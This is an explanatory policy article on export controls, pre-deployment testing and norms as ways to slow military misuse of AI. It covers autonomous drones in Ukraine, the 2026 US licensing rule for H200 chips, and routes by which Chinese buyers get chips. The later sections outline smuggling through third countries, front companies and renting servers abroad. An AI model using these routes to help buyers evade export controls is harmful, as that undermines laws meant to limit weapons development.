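# Export controls, pre-deployment testing and allied norms as ways to slow military misuse of AI

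## What military misuse of AI is, and where each measure acts

Military misuse of AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces or armed groups for aggression, unlawful attacks, weapons of mass destruction or reckless escalation. Governments and researchers have proposed three measures against it, often together. Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses. Pre-deployment testing measures a model's dangerous abilities, and how well its safeguards hold, before anyone releases it or puts it into service. Norms are standards of conduct that states expect of one another, whether or not a treaty makes them binding. Proponents of these measures mostly hope to make misuse slower and more expensive, and few expect to stop it altogether.

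### Four kinds of misuse

AI can make aggression easier, mainly by making precise weapons cheap. *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* (Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis, The National Interest, 2024) puts the price of a small drone that a pilot steers by video at about $400, while a Javelin anti-tank missile can cost $200,000 or more. It gives the drone a success rate of 50 to 80 percent and the Javelin about 90 percent. Even if only half the drones succeed, each successful strike costs about $800, compared with more than $220,000 for a Javelin priced at $200,000. The comparison is crude because the drone carries little explosive. Matching one heavy artillery shell takes dozens of drones, each with its own pilot, but AI could remove the need for pilots.

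Russia appears to be moving that way. On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, Hubina (2025) quoted the service as saying that the drone can search for and select targets by itself, and that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. The information comes from one side in the war, so Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) uses conditional wording.

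An attack can also be unlawful or careless. The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to call off a strike if the target turns out to be civilian. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no human was steering. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group was sending radio signals. Investigators found that they carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. They believe that an operator sends such a drone towards a target such as a petrol station, and that its software then picks the exact point of impact, such as a propane tank. If so, a person still made the gravest decision, which was to attack the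 station. The strike's legality depends partly on unpublished facts, such as whether the station supplied troops. Autonomy meant that nobody could turn the drones away once people came into view.

Help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks is different because the model supplies expertise or labour and may never be used in a weapon itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry most about terrorists using AI systems with the skills of a good hacker or virologist. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Espionage falls short of an armed attack, but breaking into a power grid would take much the same skills.

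Finally, speed or error can escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study group report, warns that leaning too heavily on AI in military decisions can lead to unintended engagements and leave diplomats too little time. There seems to be no public, dated case of an AI system causing this. The usual precedent involves older automation. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. The fear is that faster systems reacting to one another would leave no time for that sort of judgement.

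Most policy writing on military misuse of AI focuses on rival states, then on terrorists and militias. It should also cover a country's own armed forces, as the argument over the US Maven targeting system and the 2026 strikes on Iran shows.

People also disagree about where ordinary military use ends and misuse begins. Ukraine is itself testing drones that select their own targets, in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to a former defence minister cited by Meduza. Both armies are misusing AI if such weapons are wrong in themselves, but a defender can use the same drone properly if misuse depends on the purpose of the war or the choice of target. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue from the defender's side, as a question of survival as well as ethics. The heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross lean towards judging the weapon,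 and on 24 August 2026 they renewed a call for specific bans and restrictions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. Mishra and colleagues point out that AI might improve targeting and so spare civilians, in which case a broad ban would also lead to civilian deaths.

States have not agreed on what counts as military misuse of AI. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how a conference in Geneva ended that November without opening treaty negotiations, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Licensing officers and model testers still need something definite to look for, so in practice governments write rules about who the user is and about a few abilities that almost everyone considers dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon.

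### From chips to the battlefield

The most capable AI systems depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests, and they want states to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. The analogy rests on chips being physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike algorithms.

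During training, the chips adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are in effect the finished model, so anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private can sell access over the internet, watch for abuse and cut off customers. If it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use of that model or cut off access.

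An armed force then has to adapt the model to its own purposes. Mishra and colleagues give the example of researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China, who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. They also note that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use, so a small state that can't afford to train a model can license one. The last step is fielding, when units use the system in operations.

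| Step | What an armed force or its supplier needs | Where the measures act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Advanced processors, or the machines to make them | Export controls; agreement among allies not to sell what one of them has refused |
| Training | Many chips running together for weeks or months | Export controls, by limiting the compute on hand |
| Weights | A copy of the finished model, by development, download or theft | Export controls on models; testing before a developer publishes the weights |
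| Access | An account with a company that runs the model | Testing before release; checks on customers |
| Adaptation | Military data, engineers, links to sensors and weapons | Controls on military end uses; norms |
| Fielding | Commanders willing to rely on the system | Norms; testing and legal review by the armed forces themselves |

Almost everything in the early steps is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is an example. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, an Nvidia spokesperson described the Jetson Orin line as consumer-grade, sold to students, developers and startups, and not designed for military purposes. An official can learn little from the product about what the buyer will do with it, so governments use licences. A licence is a government's permission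 for a particular transfer, and officials can consider the buyer, the destination and the declared use when deciding whether to grant it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licensing in the United States.

The same drone also shows how much these measures can miss. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, noted that Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. The software on it had to recognise a few kinds of target and follow stored images of the terrain, which requires neither a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) nor a public release that a tester could delay. Controls on the largest chips and tests of frontier models therefore mostly affect hacking, weapons expertise and large-scale analysis or planning. They do much less against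 cheap autonomous drones. The remaining measures are controls on small components, which are easy to resell, and norms, which the attacker may not accept.

Each measure also reaches different groups. Pre-deployment testing covers developers who are willing or required to wait for the results. Norms restrain armed forces whose governments want to follow them. Neither measure reaches a hostile army with its own models, so outsiders can slow it only by restricting what it can obtain, as export controls do.

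### Who has proposed combining them

The declared goal of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is American dominance in AI. Under the plan, the United States sells its chips, models and software to any country that joins its AI alliance, and keeps advanced compute from adversaries. Officials are to explore location verification for chips, work with intelligence agencies to find diverted chips, and extend controls on chip-making machines to their sub-systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, is to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

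The plan's demands on allies are mostly about trade. They are to adopt American export controls and not to backfill by selling what the United States has refused to sell. If allies backfill, under the plan Washington should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The White House was scornful about norms of conduct, complaining of "vague 'codes of conduct'" from international bodies. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Depp remarked that the United States had proposed many such codes itself, such as the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

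*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, came out a few months before the plan. They expect deterrence, rather than controls, to hold back a superpower, with each great power ready to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The measures relevant here are aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Governments would run mandatory tests of models' safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. States would also agree never to allow publication of the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues want China to join this arrangement, and cite American cooperation with the Soviet Union over nuclear,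 biological and chemical arms as a precedent. They also favour AI-enabled weapons for national defence, so their proposal would not restrict most military use by the great powers.

The earlier proposal, by De Luca-Baratta and Curtis, focuses on software, chiefly algorithms that could let a swarm of drones find and attack targets with no human involved. They want the president to bar federally funded researchers from publishing code for algorithms with potential combat uses unless BIS grants a waiver. They also propose sanctions on irresponsible actors, including those in allied countries. Countries that enforce comparable safety standards would get exemptions and a place in a closed research exchange. The plan does not include government testing before a model's release; the closest measure is a set of guidelines on matters such as human oversight and supply-chain auditing. The National Interest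 article supports the aim of international rules but objects that existing efforts have few means of enforcement, so unscrupulous newcomers can exploit others' restraint.

The sharpest conflict among the three is over open weights. The White House wants the government to encourage American open models because businesses and researchers abroad may build on them, and because Chinese models compete for the same users. Hendrycks and his co-authors would forbid publishing models above a danger threshold, and De Luca-Baratta and Curtis would make it much harder to publish algorithms with combat uses. A government cannot easily both encourage and restrict publication of the same model, and the Action Plan leaves the decision to the developer.

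### Why the aim is delay

Proponents of these measures are fairly open about their limits. Hendrycks and colleagues write that security features built into chips "are not intended to achieve perfect security" but would reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work. They consider it implausible that American companies could protect their model weights against the most capable states without crippling themselves. The National Interest article says its proposals would at least slow adversaries' adoption of autonomous weapons. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in The Cairo Review, also describes the American export controls of October 2022 as an attempt to slow China's progress. How much delay such controls cause is a contested empirical question.

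Proposals differ on how to use the time gained. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis want allied militaries to use it to adapt, and diplomats to work out how to enforce international standards. The Action Plan emphasizes testing American models. Because these models are ahead, their risks are likely to show what adversaries will soon have, which gives defenders a chance to prepare. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who hope for a standoff in which no great power dares to race for superintelligence, would use the time to increase transparency and develop ways to verify what other powers are building.

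None of this happens by itself, and the other side can use the same months or years. Ruby Scanlon, in her comments for CNAS, warned that broad restrictions that allies do not share may strengthen competitors, because foreign firms take the sales and American firms lose the revenue that pays for research. Delay can also end suddenly. A leaky chip control still keeps some chips out of reach, but once a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, access to that model can no longer be delayed.

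## How an export licence for AI chips is decided

The US government decides AI chip export licences one application at a time. Suppose an internet company in Shenzhen orders 10,000 H200s from Nvidia. The H200 is an AI processor released in 2024 that can still train large models, though Nvidia has since released faster ones. Before shipping the chips, Nvidia has to establish whether the H200 needs a licence for China. If it does, BIS and three other government departments decide whether this buyer may have the chips.

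### Measuring the chip

Nvidia does the first step itself, by comparing the chip with the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of dual-use items. AI chips fall under an entry numbered 3A090, which rates them by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of each operation)

The formula includes a 2 because engineers by convention count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Data sheets usually include this doubling already, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip performs more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP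 counts.

Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. A second test covers smaller data-centre chips that a buyer could combine. These need a licence if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Chips with a somewhat lower performance density fall into a lower tier of the same entry.

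Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros. The rule uses the figure without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Using 16-bit numbers gives the same TPP, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 36,000.

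| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licensing policy for a buyer in China since January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | 138 | about 1,100 | 205 | Below the 3A090 thresholds |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

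The Jetson AGX Orin is the most powerful model in the family of small computers that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones. It is still far below the licensing threshold, so only rules about the buyer or the destination country can keep one from an army.

The 4,800 threshold sits just below the 4,992 of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip when the controls began in October 2022. As far as the public record shows, nobody derived it from a military requirement. The first version of the rule also included a test of how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China a variant with slower links. BIS dropped that test a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of only about 2,400 but very fast memory, which helps a great deal in running a finished model. In April 2025, Washington required a licence for the H20 too. This is probably why the newest rule covers memory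 as well as TPP.

### The rule of January 2026

Until the end of 2025, applications to send H200s to China met a presumption of denial, so officials refused them unless there was an exceptional reason to approve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change applies to chips already on sale in the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and BIS appears to have chosen these products first and then set the limits to include them, since the limits are slightly above the MI325X on both measures.

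An exporter must certify nine things to qualify for case-by-case review. Several of them protect American customers and have little to do with armed forces. Nvidia, for example, must show that the Chinese sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American users. The combined TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half the combined TPP that American customers have received for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. For a single model, this is the same as half the number of chips, so if American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau.

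The cap keeps China's supply of the chip model below America's. It is a poor limit on military use because it rises with American sales and is not based on how many chips a weapons laboratory might need.

Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent American laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory must be free of Chinese control and have no stake in the deal, and it may test a sample that it picks from each batch. This prevents exporters from shipping a better chip under an approved chip's name, but it doesn't provide any information about the buyer.

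TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to go to the United States first for testing. The rule favours only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from any third country still face a presumption of denial. The government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff was probably the easiest way for the government to take a share of the sale.

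The remaining certificates cover the buyer and the use. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no blacklisted party is involved. The Shenzhen company must describe the physical security of its data centre and how it screens its own customers to stop military users from renting the chips over a network. Nvidia must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

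If the buyer runs a cloud business, two further promises cover what is trained on the chips. The buyer may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application unless BIS agrees, and it may not give military parties remote access to an algorithm trained on them. Read literally, the first promise would stop the buyer from publishing such weights without BIS's agreement. Alibaba, for example, runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, and it can't disclose in advance everyone who will download them. The rule does not mention publication, so it is unclear whether BIS would treat an open release as a breach.

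Everything else stays under a presumption of denial, including Blackwell chips for China and all chips of this class for the other arms-embargoed countries and for Chinese companies' sites abroad. The Shenzhen company could therefore get individual consideration for a data centre at home but near-automatic refusal for an identical one in another country.

### Who makes the decision

Once Nvidia files, BIS registers the application and refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Under Executive Order 12981, which has governed the process since 1995, each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. If they disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a higher committee, which votes, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The whole process is supposed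 to take at most 90 days. An approval covers the stated chips, quantity, buyer and use, and breaking its conditions is an offence.

The Pentagon can comment on an application but cannot veto it, and the officials who run the procedure have a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If they are right, the nine certificates may have received less scrutiny than the text of the rule suggests. The Commerce Department has responded to critics that the rule adds significant national security requirements that an applicant must meet before qualifying for individual review.

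Outsiders can rarely check these decisions, because the government normally keeps licence applications confidential. However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee on request, according to the office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, who used the law with Senator Elizabeth Warren to demand H200 records. In November 2026 a committee chair published some licensing information.

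### What Washington approved and Beijing let in

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. It also alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in some sales. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

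BIS approved about a quarter of the chips companies had asked for, which is still a large number. If they were all H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of roughly 387,000 B200s. Nvidia and AMD could ship them all within the 50 percent cap only if they had supplied American customers with about 1.76 million chips of the same models.

Very few H200 chips reached China at first. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten buyers and that none had received a delivery. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

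The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology and to buy Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, which China had approved under its own case-by-case system. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

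By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong may satisfy both US and Chinese rules. US policy favours buyers located in China, and US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which explains a November rule that extended licensing to some data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Beijing's limits apply to the mainland.

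The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at $25,000 a chip, well below unofficial prices in China, that amounts to fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as Chinese sales, or one of the numbers is wrong. Those sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter.

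On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with President Trump, had resigned the week before. Going into December 2026, the January rule still stands, but Nvidia is not using its licences and Beijing has yet to approve imports on a large scale.

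Washington's licence refusals kept the H200 out of legal trade with China until the end of 2025. For much of 2026, Beijing limited the trade more tightly than Washington did. The number of chips delivered is therefore not enough to measure how far American controls slowed China in 2026, because it doesn't separate the effects of the two governments' limits.

### Rules aimed at military buyers

A chip's TPP is the same whether the buyer is a hospital or a missile designer, so BIS also has rules about end users and end uses. The January certificates use the definitions in those rules.

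The military end-user rule has the broadest wording. A "military end user" is a country's armed forces, national police or intelligence services, or anyone else whose activities are intended to support a military end use. "Military end use" means building an item into a weapon or other military equipment, or helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. For China, the rule requires a licence for a list of less sensitive goods that could otherwise ship without one. An H200 needs a licence anyway, so for the Shenzhen order the definitions serve mainly as a test the buyer must pass.

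BIS publishes a list of military end users it has identified, but a company that isn't on the list can still be one, so exporters have to check buyers themselves. Under the law, being aware of a high probability that a buyer is a military end user counts as knowing it. A seller therefore can't ignore an obvious sign, such as a delivery address on a naval base, and then claim it didn't know.

The Entity List, which BIS started in 1997, names particular companies, institutes and people. A committee of several departments can add a name by majority vote if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the party threatens US national security or foreign policy. Removing a name takes a unanimous vote. Once a party is listed, an exporter usually needs a licence to send it anything that US export rules cover, including ordinary electronics, and these licences are usually refused.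 In 2015 the committee listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build supercomputers that US officials believed served nuclear weapons work. The Entity List works best in cases like this one, where the military user is clear, the project is known and the user cannot easily replace the product.

A listing covers only the legal entity it names, so a separately registered subsidiary can keep buying even if a listed company owns all of it. BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. After a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until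 10 January 2027, so the older, looser treatment still applies in December 2026.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China would likewise extend by two months its suspension of a ban on sending dual-use goods to sixteen American organisations. The exchange is understandable as diplomacy, but it also lets a Chinese arms maker's subsidiary keep buying whatever an unlisted Chinese company may buy, for reasons unrelated to whether the subsidiary has become less dangerous.

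Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD appear on a different list, the Pentagon's register of alleged Chinese military companies. Its main legal effect is to restrict the Pentagon's own contracting, and it does not in itself require or forbid an export licence. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to companies on the register. That percentage matches the chips approved for the four companies, 272,000 of 879,000, but far fewer were delivered. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to the register only after their licences were approved. This does not apply to Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025.

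McGuire's complaint is still persuasive. The Pentagon has labelled these firms military companies, while another department has accepted them as civilian customers. Both decisions can be lawful because the definitions differ. The Pentagon can list a company for its ties to the armed forces or its part in China's defence industrial base. The tests under the export rule are whether the company's activities are intended to support military uses and whether these particular chips are for such a use.

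### Can a control reach only the military?

A narrow control lets American firms keep their civilian customers and lets Chinese universities, hospitals and carmakers get the chips they need. It also gives Beijing less reason to retaliate and allies less reason to object. The trade it still allows can be very large. AsiaOne's November report on the Hong Kong stockpile also says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

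Targeting works if officials can tell military buyers from civilian ones and if the civilian buyers keep what they buy. Both conditions are doubtful in China. Its government has a declared policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies and universities are supposed to share technology with the armed forces. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. Many Chinese companies probably have no military business, but officials in Washington can't tell which ones, and a company that has none now may be unable to refuse it later.

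The January rule relies on promises to address this. Nvidia certifies what the buyer has told it, and the buyer commits to screening its cloud customers. In effect, a Chinese company must turn away its own country's army. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certificates by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but its officers can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Someone at Tencent can also give a military institute computing time without moving any chips, and so without the paperwork that a shipment leaves.

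The number of chips approved makes the problem worse. An army may need hundreds of chips to adapt an existing model to planning or image analysis, and 0.1% of the approved 879,000 is about 880. A control that lets civilian buyers have this many chips must therefore prevent almost all diversion to keep the armed forces from getting enough. A broad ban makes chips scarce and expensive for everyone, so military users must compete for them or smuggle them. Even so, public tender documents suggest that some Chinese military bodies bought banned Nvidia chips in small lots.

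A broad control blocks a lot of harmless work. BYD's 4,000 chips, for example, were plausibly for driver-assistance software, but a broad rule meant to stop the army would refuse BYD too. Such a rule also gives Chinese companies that were content with American suppliers a reason to finance Chinese ones.

Targeting seems most useful against buyers that are few, identifiable and short of alternatives, such as a named weapons institute or a front company for North Korea. It is least convincing for large cloud providers whose government can requisition their services, but the H200 rule applies it to buyers of this kind.

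### Whether to sell older chips

The argument for selling is mostly about markets and dependence. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers will buy chips from somebody. If they buy Nvidia's, they write software for Nvidia's system, their money pays for American research, and Chinese rivals such as Huawei lose orders that would help them improve. BIS similarly justifies the January rule by the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took the same side in late November, seeing no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*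 (2026).

Who should decide is also disputed. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill from Mast that would have required licences for certain chips by statute, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. He endorsed a post arguing that the bill would limit the president's options in dealing with China, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. A president who can loosen and tighten controls can use them to bargain, but restrictions on military suppliers then become part of the bargaining, as the suspended Affiliates Rule shows.

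Opponents think the chips are worth more to China than the sales are to the United States. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes a hearing at which lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more access to advanced American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and armed forces. Mast told the hearing that China would probably win the race if Nvidia could sell freely.

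In March he made the military case more strongly, claiming in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that such chips were behind everything happening in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. That overstates their role, since cheap attack drones run on much smaller computers. The military risk from H200 sales lies more in hacking, intelligence analysis and planning.

The H200 is older than the B200 but has 44 percent of its TPP, so a buyer with enough electricity and networking equipment can make up much of the difference by using more than twice as many. This is clumsy and expensive, and it may not work well for the very largest training runs, but it would be adequate for many military purposes.

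Much of the disagreement is about whether an extra H200 in China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. Events in 2026 mostly favour the opponents for the near term. By the end of October, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. This suggests that Chinese chips were not filling the gap. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials were prepared to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese processors. If Beijing can maintain that division, it gets American chips for training, where its own are weakest, and keeps a protected market for its manufacturers everywhere else. American sales would then do little to hold Huawei back.

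Supporters can reply that Beijing would be unlikely to restrict the H200 if it didn't fear dependence, and that this fear shows the strategy could work at larger volumes. The reply has some merit, but James judged that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese products had already taken over the market. The revenue argument also depends on volume. At $25,000 each, all the chips that BIS approved would have brought in about $22 billion, enough to fund a good deal of research. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia booked in its August-to-October quarter is small for the company.

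Wrongly approving a sale is harder to correct than wrongly refusing one, because Washington can't recall a chip from a Chinese data centre. It can approve a refused sale the following year, though sellers will have lost some customers. If the concern is military misuse, that favours refusing large sales to companies the Pentagon regards as tied to the Chinese armed forces, at least until BIS has a better way to check how the chips are used than taking the buyer's word. The case for selling small numbers of chips to a carmaker is much stronger.

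## Smuggling, rented computing power and enforcement

Refusing a licence slows an army only if the buyer can't get the chips, or the use of them, some other way. Chinese organisations have found several ways, including smuggling, which is a crime under US law, and renting chips in other countries, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Renting has probably given Chinese companies at least as much computing power as smuggling has.

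### Ways round a chip control

The simplest way to smuggle chips is to resell them through a third country. A distributor in Malaysia, for example, buys servers that it is allowed to own and then ships them to China. US export law still applies to the chips after the first sale, so the second shipment needs a licence even if no American is involved. Enforcing this is hard because the distributor, its records and the servers are all abroad.

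Front companies hide the real buyer. The owners register a new firm with no visible tie to China, and a seller that checks the name against US blacklists finds nothing. If BIS later lists the firm, the owners can register another. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutes acquire the chips directly.

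When the licence requirement depended only on where the chips were going, a large Chinese company could order them openly through a subsidiary in Singapore.

With remote access, only data has to cross a border. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. They don't appear to have broken any law. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

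The largest Chinese developers depend on computing power rented abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but most likely prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on American soil.

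Armed forces have even more reason to worry about foreigners seeing their data, so a weapons institute would probably prefer a few hundred smuggled chips in its own building to thousands of rented ones in Malaysia. Rented chips can help an army more indirectly, if a civilian company trains a general-purpose model on them, brings the weights home and lets military engineers adapt it.

### How many chips

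Most estimates use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. An H200 counts as roughly one because it calculates at the same speed and differs mainly in memory.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives the fullest estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate is higher, at 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

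The bottom of that range is close to the documented total, so it could be right only if reporters and prosecutors had already found nearly everything, which seems unlikely. However, the documented total includes unproven accusations, and it would shrink if one of the larger ones turned out to be false.

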